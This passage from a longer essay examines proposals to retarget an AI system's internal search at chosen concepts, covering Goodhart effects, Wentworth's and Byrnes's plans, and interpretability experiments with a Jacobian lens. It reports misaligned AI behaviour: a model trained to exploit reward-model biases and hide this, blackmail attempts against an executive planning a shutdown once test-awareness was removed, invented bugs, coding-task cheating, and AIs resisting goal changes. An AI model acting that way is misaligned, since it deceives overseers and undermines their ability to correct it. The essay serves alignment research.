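The maze agent's pattern for "door" might be a number that is high whenever a door is in view. A planner needs a score for a whole route, so engineers have to decide how to calculate that score from the pattern's value at each step. The concept doesn't include a rule for this, because recognising a door doesn't require one. If a route's score is the pattern's highest value at any step, the agent can get a high score by glimpsing a door on its way somewhere else. If the score is the average over the route, the agent does best by standing where it can see several doors and never going through one.

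The choice is harder for a target like "what the user intends", because a long plan can change what the user intends. Somebody has to decide whether the plan should serve the user's present intention or their later one. If it serves the later one, the system could score well by persuading the user to want something easy to achieve.

Engineers also have to decide what the score applies to. If it applies to what the agent will see, painting a door on a wall counts as success. Scoring the agent's predicted state of the world is better, because an agent that knows the door is only paint will predict no door. But the planner can only evaluate plans using its own model, so a plan for which the model wrongly predicts a door scores as well as one that leads to a real door. The engineers want the concept to be true of the world, but the search looks for plans that activate it in the model's predictions.

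### Choosing the plan with the luckiest error

Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system estimates each plan's value with an independent error that follows the same curve, and picks the plan with the highest estimate.

With ten plans, the winner's true value averages about 1.09, but the system judges it to be worth about 2.18. With a million plans, the true value rises to about 3.4 and the judged value to about 6.9. On average, half of the winner's judged value is real and half is error, however many plans there are. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimiser's curse. A perfect judge would have got 1.54 with ten plans and 4.86 with a million, so the errors lose about 29% of the possible gain in both cases. Searching more plans still finds better ones on average, despite the overestimate.

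That changes if a few errors are very large. Suppose one plan in a thousand happens to exploit a flaw in the concept, which adds at least 10 points to the plan's score. One in four of these errors adds at least 20 points, and one in a hundred adds at least 100. The true values stay the same.

| Plans compared | Winner's true value, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, with rare enormous errors |
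|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.01 |

A comparison of ten plans rarely includes a flawed one. Among a million plans, about a thousand are flawed, and the highest-scoring plan is usually the one with the largest error, often several hundred points. Its true value is about that of a randomly chosen plan.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The proof assumes that a plan's error is independent of its true value. If the errors have a heavy tail (extreme errors are not very rare) and the true values have a light tail, the true value of the selected plans falls back to the average as selection gets stronger. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail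 and the true values have no upper limit, the true value of the selected plans keeps growing.

The difference comes from how quickly large values become rare. On a bell curve, a value above 5 is about 110 times rarer than a value above 4, so a high total most likely combines some merit with some favorable error. In the example with enormous errors, doubling the size of an error makes it only four times rarer, so the search can reach a high total through error alone.

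Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly followed a rough bell curve. One model's scores on random strings were ambiguous, but a search for high-scoring strings found nothing above about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary answers. This is mildly reassuring about reward models of that size. A concept inside a planner would need its own test, and Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy tails are common in the real world.

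They also think real errors probably depend on value, and this can do damage even with light tails. Suppose the system judges every plan worth more than 1 or less than −1 perfectly, and judges the ordinary plans in between with an error whose standard deviation is 2. Among a million plans, the best is worth nearly 5, and the system scores it correctly. But some ordinary plan will have an error of 9 or more in its favor, so the system will choose it, although its true value is below 1. Something similar could happen if a concept is accurate about familiar situations and unreliable about strange ones, since the search will find the most promising plans among the strange ones.

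### Agents that look for flaws in their own evaluator

Alex Turner, who suggested the term "general-purpose planning" under the name TurnTrout, thinks that bad designs cause much of this trouble. He and Garrett Baker argue this in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). An adversarial input is one that makes a system give a badly wrong answer. They object to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and aims only for a high score from another part, the evaluator. In such a design, a plan that fools the evaluator into giving a high score meets the first part's goal.

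They imagine a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could make the child care about working hard, or make him care about choosing plans that she would rate as hard work. At first, the two children would behave alike. But as the second child learns more about his mother, he notices that she gives slightly better marks to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, on whom she has a crush. If he became clever enough, he might find some meaningless scribble that his model of her would rate in the millions.

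To prevent this, the evaluator would have to avoid extreme mistakes on every plan the system can consider. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. Turner and Baker think a simpler goal wouldn't help, because an evaluator that only counts diamonds would also have to avoid extreme mistakes on all of those plans. For the same reason, they object to giving an agent a fixed scoring rule and having it choose the highest-scoring of all possible plans.

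Engineers could retarget the search at an overseer's approval or at something the overseer values, such as hard work. If the target is "what the overseer would approve", the search will look for ways to get approval, including manipulating the overseer. If the target is "hard work", fooling the overseer gains nothing, but the search will still choose whatever scores highest on the AI's own imperfect concept of hard work.

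Turner argues that a sensible agent wouldn't search that way. People consider two or three plans for most things and avoid lines of thought they expect to mislead them. An agent that wants diamonds has the same reason to avoid plans that would fool it about what counts as a diamond, because such plans lead to fewer diamonds.

One commenter doubted that people are such a good model, because they invent cults and crazy ideologies even though they consider few plans. The commenter also argued that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to do as much thinking as one. Turner replied that much of this harm comes from other people trying to take advantage, though he conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. Another objection was that an AI that takes the best of all plans would outcompete one that doesn't. Turner thinks the reverse, because the first AI wastes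 computation on finding traps and then on defending itself against them.

Rohin Shah accepted that rewarding a system for fooling its evaluator is dangerous, but thought Turner's alternative had a similar problem. The mother might raise a child who values difficult things that require hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner answered that values need not be perfect, since a person who lost one of their many small habits around sweets would still like sweets. But Shah was more worried about a wrong concept than an incomplete one. If engineers reward an AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", because that thought led to diamonds in training, the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

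He also doubted that reflection solves the problem. An AI that runs diamond factories may find a cheaper method that leaves some impurities, and it then has to decide whether the result is still a diamond. Even without any trickery, it has a strong reason to look for cheap things that its concept of a diamond still includes.

Shah's objection is the stronger one for retargeting, where a wrong concept is the main danger. Wentworth's general-purpose search doesn't reduce that danger much by working through constraints and considering few complete plans, because 20 constraints that each rule out half of the remaining plans leave about one in a million. If the concept supplied those constraints, its flaws would have roughly as much influence as if the system had written out a million plans and compared them.

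### A question about souls

One critic of Wentworth's plan compares the problem to meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A modern listener probably thinks that souls are the wrong thing to ask about, and that the altruist really cares about something like whether animals can suffer. The listener could explain this to a patient altruist, or just answer the question the altruist seems to mean. Either way, the listener has to work out what "soul" would have referred to if the altruist had known more.

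An AI's concepts may need the same kind of interpretation, because training only makes them as precise as the task requires. Suppose every door in the training mazes has hinges, leads to another room and is something people would call a door. Nothing in training distinguishes these three descriptions. Once engineers point the search at the concept, the agent will probably behave well at first. Then it meets a curtained archway, a cupboard and a drawbridge, and the descriptions no longer apply to the same objects. As the agent learns more, its concept will settle on one of the three without the engineers choosing which.

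The candidates for "what the user intends" might include what the user asked for, what they had in mind, and what they would want if they understood the consequences. These are the same for most everyday requests, but they differ on the large, unusual tasks for which people would most want a capable AI. The critic adds that the engineers' own understanding doesn't help much, because even if they could define the target perfectly, the search would use the AI's version of it.

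### Ghosts and ontology shifts

Wentworth described the underlying difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), before he proposed to retarget the search. He points out that people care mostly about things they infer and never observe. For example, he wants people he will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy to him.

An AI that learned his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds could easily miss this. He would give low marks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but might not notice a massacre that nobody reported. The AI might conclude that he prefers massacres to stay out of the news.

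Telling the AI to care about the real thing raises another problem, because people's values make sense only within their own picture of the world, and that picture may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that shares this person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, while an AI with a better picture may have nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost. Wentworth called this the primary conceptual barrier to alignment. He allowed one major exception, an AI that purely imitates people, which fits his later guess about human mimicry.

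Retargeting avoids part of this problem because the target is a concept in the AI's own model, which the search can use directly. The engineers still have to establish that the AI's concept matches theirs, and the theorem about natural latents doesn't guarantee a match for a concept like ghosts.

A match can also break later, if the AI's concepts change in an ontology shift and the search's goal input still refers to an old one. If the AI only makes the old concept more accurate, this may cause no problem. But it might split the concept in two and keep updating a version that the goal input doesn't refer to. Or it might stop using the concept, as an AI aimed at the happiness of ghosts would after learning that ghosts don't exist. The pattern that represented the concept would still respond weakly to some things, and a strong search would look for whatever activated it most, perhaps recordings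 of cheerful voices in empty houses.

Wentworth sets two conditions: the AI should cope well with such shifts, and it should not be a superintelligence. These limit the plan to systems that are clever enough to reinterpret a goal sensibly but not powerful enough to do irreparable damage if they fail. He does not show that such a range of capability exists.

### A target that fails gracefully

One remedy is the kind of target Wentworth hoped for, which does little harm if it is slightly wrong. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he calls this property a "basin-of-corrigibility". A system aimed at a roughly correct version of "accept correction from the overseers" would let them improve the target, and the improved target would make the system more willing to accept the next improvement. If each round removed half of the remaining error, ten rounds would leave about a thousandth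 of it.

Human values lack this property. If the AI's version of them left out privacy, the AI would have no particular reason to let anyone add it later, because a plan that included privacy would score worse by its current standard.

The rounds of correction work only if the original error doesn't affect the system's willingness to accept them, and a strong search makes such an error more likely to matter. Suppose the concept scores a plan by how many of the overseers' corrections the system would refuse, with fewer being better. A plan could score a perfect zero by keeping the overseers from ever seeing anything to correct. A better concept would rule out such plans, but the engineers would have to anticipate the problem or discover it by testing the system while it is still weak.

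### Limiting the search

Engineers could also make the search less thorough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect measure was likely to improve performance on the true goal at first and then make it worse. This matches the right-hand column of the table, where the best result comes from a search of moderate strength.

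Quantilisation is a method for staying in that range. The system draws plans from some ordinary source, such as the plans people usually make, and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction. In the example with enormous errors, the average true value is about 1.2 when picking from the top 10% and about 1.7 when picking from the top 1%, but roughly zero when picking from the top 0.1%, which consists almost entirely of flawed plans. Engineers who didn't know how common the flaws were could not tell where to stop. A commenter under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* described the method as a dial that trades capability for safety, and pointed out that the ordinary plans have to come from somewhere. An AI that only chooses among the plans people usually make will be of limited use on problems that people can't solve.

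Capping the score is simpler, and Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic result. But a cap doesn't ensure that the system picks a good plan. If the system in the example stopped counting at 5 points, about 1,200 of the million plans would tie for first, and about 1,000 of those would be flawed.

Developers who train language models on people's ratings already use another limit, a penalty for behaving differently from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores have a heavy tail. In the example, a plan that scores at least 1,000 turns up about once in ten million tries. A system that chose such plans one time in 100 would raise its average score by at least 10, with a penalty of about 0.1. If it instead chose plans that score at least 100,000 one time in 10,000, its average would again rise by at least 10,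 but the penalty would be only about 0.0015. The system could therefore get a very high average score while behaving almost exactly like the original model, except on the rare occasions when it did something extreme.

### Refining the concept through training

The critic who told the story about souls preferred to improve the concept. Engineers would make the choice of target part of training, for instance by rewarding the network when its search aims at the right thing, instead of finding a finished concept and pointing the search at it. Training would then favor a precise concept, because the system's performance would depend on it. For example, an agent trained to aim at doors in mazes that also contain archways and cupboards would have to learn which of these count as doors.

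Engineers would also learn how the network extends the concept while the cases are still harmless. But this works only for distinctions that appear in training and that the engineers can judge correctly. A network that has learned about archways may still be vague about drawbridges. The engineers would also need a good specification of the target. The critic thinks they may need one anyway to retarget the network at all, and warns that training on a vague or weak signal is risky. If the signal rewards the wrong thing, training will sharpen the concept in the wrong direction.

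## Carrying out the rewiring

In Wentworth's plan, engineers connect a concept the network already has to its search process by hand, as an alternative to getting a sharper target through better training. They have to express the target in the network's own internal representation, find where the outermost search call reads its goal, put the target there without disturbing the subgoals, and check that the old goal doesn't return. Researchers now have tools for parts of each step, mostly in language models, but they have tried them separately.

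### Writing the target

Wentworth expects the target to be a description composed from the network's concepts, so engineers need a format for writing one. The best candidate comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. A small change in a model's activations makes the model more likely to say some words and less likely to say others. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. They use this tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, to read the activations by listing the words whose directions match best, and to write to them by swapping one word's direction for another's.

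For example, the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" inside the model, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

As a made-up example, suppose an activation has two numbers, the direction for "red" is (1, 0), and the direction for "door" is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4.6, 0.8) is then 4 parts "red" and 1 part "door". Exchanging the amounts gives 1 part "red" and 4 parts "door", which is (3.4, 3.2). In a real network, any part of the activation that is not a combination of the two directions stays the same.

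Many parts of the network must be able to use a planner's goal. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They did this for countries, months, animals and numbers. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst, and most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the lens before the swap.

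Many operations do seem able to read a shared format, but it is poorly suited to writing descriptions. Each direction stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how the words fit together. If engineers wanted the system to accept correction from its overseer, they could write in "accept", "correction" and "overseer", but the same three words also describe an overseer who accepts correction from the system.

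Space is also limited, since only about 25 directions are typically active at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six were still readable at any point, and a change of subject cleared the old words within a few tokens. A target written there would have to be short, and engineers would have to keep rewriting it.

### Finding where the goal enters

Engineers have a reasonable checklist for finding a concept in a network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network models some part of the world if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can read that part from its activations. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, such as when the same kind of function works on the raw input, so the network did not have to learn anything. They do not include a test of whether a network simulates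 the results of its actions, as a planner does. An engineer could use the checklist to confirm that a pattern means "door", but not that some other part of the network is a planner or that a particular input holds its goal.

The network may also run several searches. A commenter under Wentworth's original post gave the example of a system that considers a camp, a café and a cinema while working out where a friend is. If engineers aimed that search at human values, it would choose the most agreeable answer instead of the most likely one, and the system would act on a false belief. The commenter asked whether engineers should retarget only the last search before the output. That would avoid this mistake, but the last search may be working on a subgoal, such as getting to the gap in the wall.

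A better clue to the overall goal may be that it stays the same while the subgoals change. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to do things that reward models are biased towards, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began its answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" In a version of the model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. Words that appear whatever the task are a sensible place to start looking for a goal. But the researchers did not try replacing these words, and the training had also taught the model a lot about reward models, so the words may reflect that knowledge and not the goal.

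They came closer to changing a decision in a test where the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed the choice in both cases. This changed a subgoal, the strategy for one decision, but the reason for choosing that strategy was represented elsewhere in the model.

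### Setting the goal and leaving the subgoals free

Many of the swaps covered every token and a band of layers. This is harmless when the task is one factual question, but in a planner it would repeat the mistake from the grid, where writing the goal into every run of the search left it unable to pursue subgoals. It would also corrupt the system's beliefs. If "red" became "door" everywhere inside the maze agent, the agent might mistake a red chair for a door. Engineers therefore need to change the concept only where it serves as the goal.

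One experiment suggests that an edit can change one use of a concept in a network and leave another alone. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read the accompanying question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers did not choose which use would change, because that depended on which processes used the part of the activations they had edited.

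Steering, which changes activations directly, is also temporary. The network recomputes its activations on each pass, so engineers would have to repeat the edit every time. A lasting change requires editing the weights. A method called ROME edits weights to change single facts, and can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When a reader asked Wentworth whether such methods made him more hopeful about his plan, he answered that he had not expected them to "Just Work" for retargeting and had not thought them very central.

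### Keeping the old goal from coming back

The lens can write to at most about 10% of the variation in the activations. The rest also carries traces of each concept, so an old goal could return from there. Gurnee and colleagues tested something similar with ordinary concepts. They measured each concept without the lens, split the result into the part that lens directions could express and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In the first task, the model named an item it had silently chosen, and a swap succeeded if the new item was among its five most likely answers. In the second, the model answered a question that needed an unstated intermediate step, and a swap succeeded if the new answer was the most likely.

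| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept that the lens can express | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the lens part at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% is the important result for retargeting. Later layers had apparently reconstructed the new concept from the remainder and written it back into the part that drives the answer. Similarly, if engineers removed "red" from the goal input, later layers might rebuild it from traces elsewhere. Holding the old goal's directions at zero in every layer would prevent this, but engineers would first need to know all those directions.

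Even that would leave some behaviour unchanged. The model that continued in Spanish used a practised skill that does not depend on these directions, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might work the same way. A reasoning model could also recover an old goal from its own written reasoning. Removing the most active lens directions hurt the model's arithmetic much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read those steps instead of holding them in its activations.

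Behavioural tests alone would not show whether a rewired system still has its old goal, because the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, which on its own would suggest a true rate below about 2%. But the model often recognised the scenario as a test. When researchers removed its internal directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. Engineers would need to test the rewired system with this recognition removed, and also examine its internals.

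They would also have to test it on the right kind of task. The study included a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. On ordinary coding requests, the lens still showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", though less strongly than before. On other prompts, the lens showed nothing unusual.

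### Choosing the moment

Engineers can make the edit too early or too late. Early in training, the network may not yet have a settled goal input or a concept of what the user intends. Later, a capable system may understand what the engineers are doing and resist. Wentworth proposes retargeting regularly, even while the search is only partly formed.

The parts of a system that engineers would want to edit may form at different times. The Sokoban network developed its way of choosing between routes in the first 1% of training, but in language models some of these parts appear only in the final stages. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with the same model before its training as an assistant. When each model processed a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and no longer felt pain, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the finished model, but only words such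 as "pain" and "now" in the earlier one. If engineers had retargeted the earlier model, much of the assistant's way of judging a situation would have formed after their edit.

An edit also has to survive later training. If the score still favours red things, gradient descent will push the model back towards pursuing them. Suppose each week of training undoes 10% of an edit. If engineers retarget every week, they never lose more than 10%, but if they wait ten weeks, only about 35% of the edit is left. They would do better to change the score as well, which makes the plan more like ordinary training.

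One commenter under Wentworth's post thought this work would eventually end. Once a system gained most of its abilities through its own thinking instead of gradient descent, it would not want its goal changed, and might even interfere with its training to prevent this. If engineers had set the right goal before then, the system would keep it. The commenter compared this to people, whose advantage over their ancestors of 50,000 years ago comes almost entirely from culture and science rather than evolution.

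This is a good reason to act early, but the commenter also assumes that the goal will survive any change in the system's concepts, and ensuring that it does is one of the hardest parts of the problem. A system that protects its goal will also protect any mistakes in it. It can protect its goal and still accept correction, as Wentworth wanted, only if accepting correction is part of the goal.

### Goals that the network hides

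The proposed defence against a system that disguises its goal is to run the tools from the start of training. The commenter who raised it had seen no good objection except that it seemed "terribly expensive".

Computation may be less of an obstacle for a tool like the Jacobian lens. Once researchers have computed the lens, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. The lens can also find goals early. In the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's readings after the model had read documents describing the cheats but before it had received any reward for cheating.

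But the researchers knew what these models were hiding. In one case they counted words from a list about deception, and in the other they looked for "reward" and "bias". Engineers monitoring a new model would have to notice an unexpected word among thousands of readings, and the model's goal might not have a one-word name.

Current models seem bad at hiding concepts from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept reached the top five words in the lens at some point in nearly every trial. A gentler instruction to ignore the concept worked better, though not perfectly. Nobody had trained these models to defeat the lens, but a developer might do so by accident. If engineers adjusted training whenever the lens showed a bad word, they would reward the network for keeping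 such words out of the lens, whether or not its goal had changed.

### What weak tools are good for

Rohin Shah's objection was that weak tools would help debate but not retargeting, and Wentworth's argument does assume great tools.

The lens falls between weak and great, and so far it is more useful for Shah's purpose. In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code and switched to inventing one. The lens showed "panic" as the model made the switch and "fake" as it began to describe the edit, before its own text contained any word suggesting deception. A judge in a debate could use that information even if the lens missed half of such cases. An older tool, the logit lens, would have been less useful, since it found neither "reward" nor "bias" in the model with the hidden objective.

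Retargeting requires every step to work. If writing the target, finding the input, setting it and keeping the old goal out each succeeded independently 70% of the time, about the best rate for swaps in the two-step questions, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. A partial failure could also leave the system pursuing a mixture of two goals, which might be harder to notice than the original goal. This supports Shah's position as long as the tools remain at this level, but it doesn't rule out better tools.

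### Setting the value of a concept

Rewiring would be easier if engineers had built the planner themselves. Steven Byrnes considers this case in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He expects future systems to resemble the brain, with one part that learns a model of the world and generates thoughts, and another, the value function, that scores how appealing each thought is. Designers would build in the value function, so they would not have to find a goal input inside a trained network.

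Byrnes compares the rewiring to what happens when a person hears their hero call the moon wonderful and becomes obsessed with it. The person now likes moon posters, moon missions and anything else that involves the moon. Byrnes models the appeal of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the appeal of its parts. If "the moon" is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and the moon makes up half of the thought of a moon poster, that thought is worth 5. Engineers would similarly give a very high value to a concept in the AI such as "human flourishing".

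He prefers a concept that the system can recognise in ordinary situations to a complicated philosophical one. He thinks the target has to be a single unit in the system's model of the world, whereas Wentworth expects engineers to compose a description of it. To find the concept, engineers could show the system videos and see which activations occur when someone says "human flourishing". They might instead find the concept of a person saying those words, so they would need to check the result with other tools.

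Finding the concept "I am being corrigible" is harder. Engineers would have to identify when the system is sincerely corrigible, which they cannot tell from its behaviour. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. In the discussion under his plan, one commenter argued that hidden motives matter less than they seem to, because a system that currently behaves well can preserve that behaviour, for instance by preparing training data that reinforces it. The reply was that a system waiting for its chance to misbehave would act the same way until it was too late to stop it.

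Engineers could set all the other values to zero, but then the system might not recharge its battery. Byrnes thinks a real system has to attach value to useful steps directly, because it can't always work out how charging the battery leads to human flourishing. He suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the learning algorithm gives new value to whatever serves the target. This is a way to replace a search's old shortcuts. But the system does not distinguish between things it values for themselves and things it values as a means, so on reflection it might decide to pursue the means for their own sake. Byrnes hopes that the target will keep the highest value.

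Someone obsessed with the moon would want to stop a supervillain from blowing it up. Byrnes argues that this person would not choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because that would be a bad plan by their present values. One reader replied that people make this kind of mistake constantly. Someone who already treats the paper as the moon will judge any correction by that standard and see it as a loss. The reader's example is people who say they value harmony but really avoid conflict, and who resist anyone who points this out.

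Byrnes lists several problems that remain open:

- Engineers have to decide how much value to give to which concepts.
- The target may break down in unusual cases as the system learns more or considers new kinds of plan. In his plan, engineers have no control over how the system then resolves it.
- The system has to learn the concept before it is willing and able to resist. He suggests keeping it in a sandbox in the meantime.
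- The tools have to work, including on the system's own intentions.

In 2023, Byrnes had no strong reason to believe the plan would or wouldn't work. Later that year, *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* gave a more favorable assessment, listing it as one of two plans that stood out as specific and practical. By the end of 2025, Byrnes had become less hopeful. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says the plan has "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all", and that he especially dislikes how it fits with a system that keeps learning and extending its concepts. He sees similarly serious problems in his alternative, which is to design a reward function inspired by human social instincts. He now thinks of the two as points on a spectrum, since a reward function also shapes what a system wants, but less directly.

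### Building the target into training

The critic who told the story about souls wanted engineers to reward the search process throughout training for having the right target. To do that, engineers must be able to read the target, and training would then favour whatever made their reading look right, even if the target itself was wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a less direct method, which they call counterfactual reflection training. They took ten thousand partly finished tasks and added a question to each, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only to answer these questions with reflections on its principles, and tested it without asking it to reflect.

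Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report its progress. A score of 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. After training, the lens showed more words such as "honestly" and "ethical", and when the researchers removed the directions for such words, the score rose to 0.22. On a second set of 100 short role-play scenarios, training cut a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the directions raised it only to 0.23, so some of that improvement must have come from something else.

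This is good evidence that training can put chosen concepts into the part of a network that guides its behaviour, without anyone first finding a goal input. The experiment doesn't show that the concepts became the model's goal, and they may instead act as reminders that influence a decision when the situation activates them.

### Reading the goal and starting again

Engineers who can't edit the goal could still read it and retrain the model. A commenter who had analysed what interpretability could achieve thought this might be more realistic than editing a system during training, though clunkier. Detection would also help other alignment schemes, such as those that train a model to imitate a slower, more trustworthy process, because engineers could check that no mesa-optimiser had appeared during training.

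The weak point is repeating the process until a network passes. Suppose one training run in ten produces the right goal, and the tool passes all of those runs but also one in 20 of the bad ones. Of 1,000 runs, 100 good ones and 45 bad ones would pass, so a network that passed would have a 69% chance of having the right goal. If only one run in 100 produced the right goal, that chance would fall to about 17%. More runs would not improve these odds. Engineers would need a better tool, a second tool that makes different mistakes, or training that produces the right goal more often.
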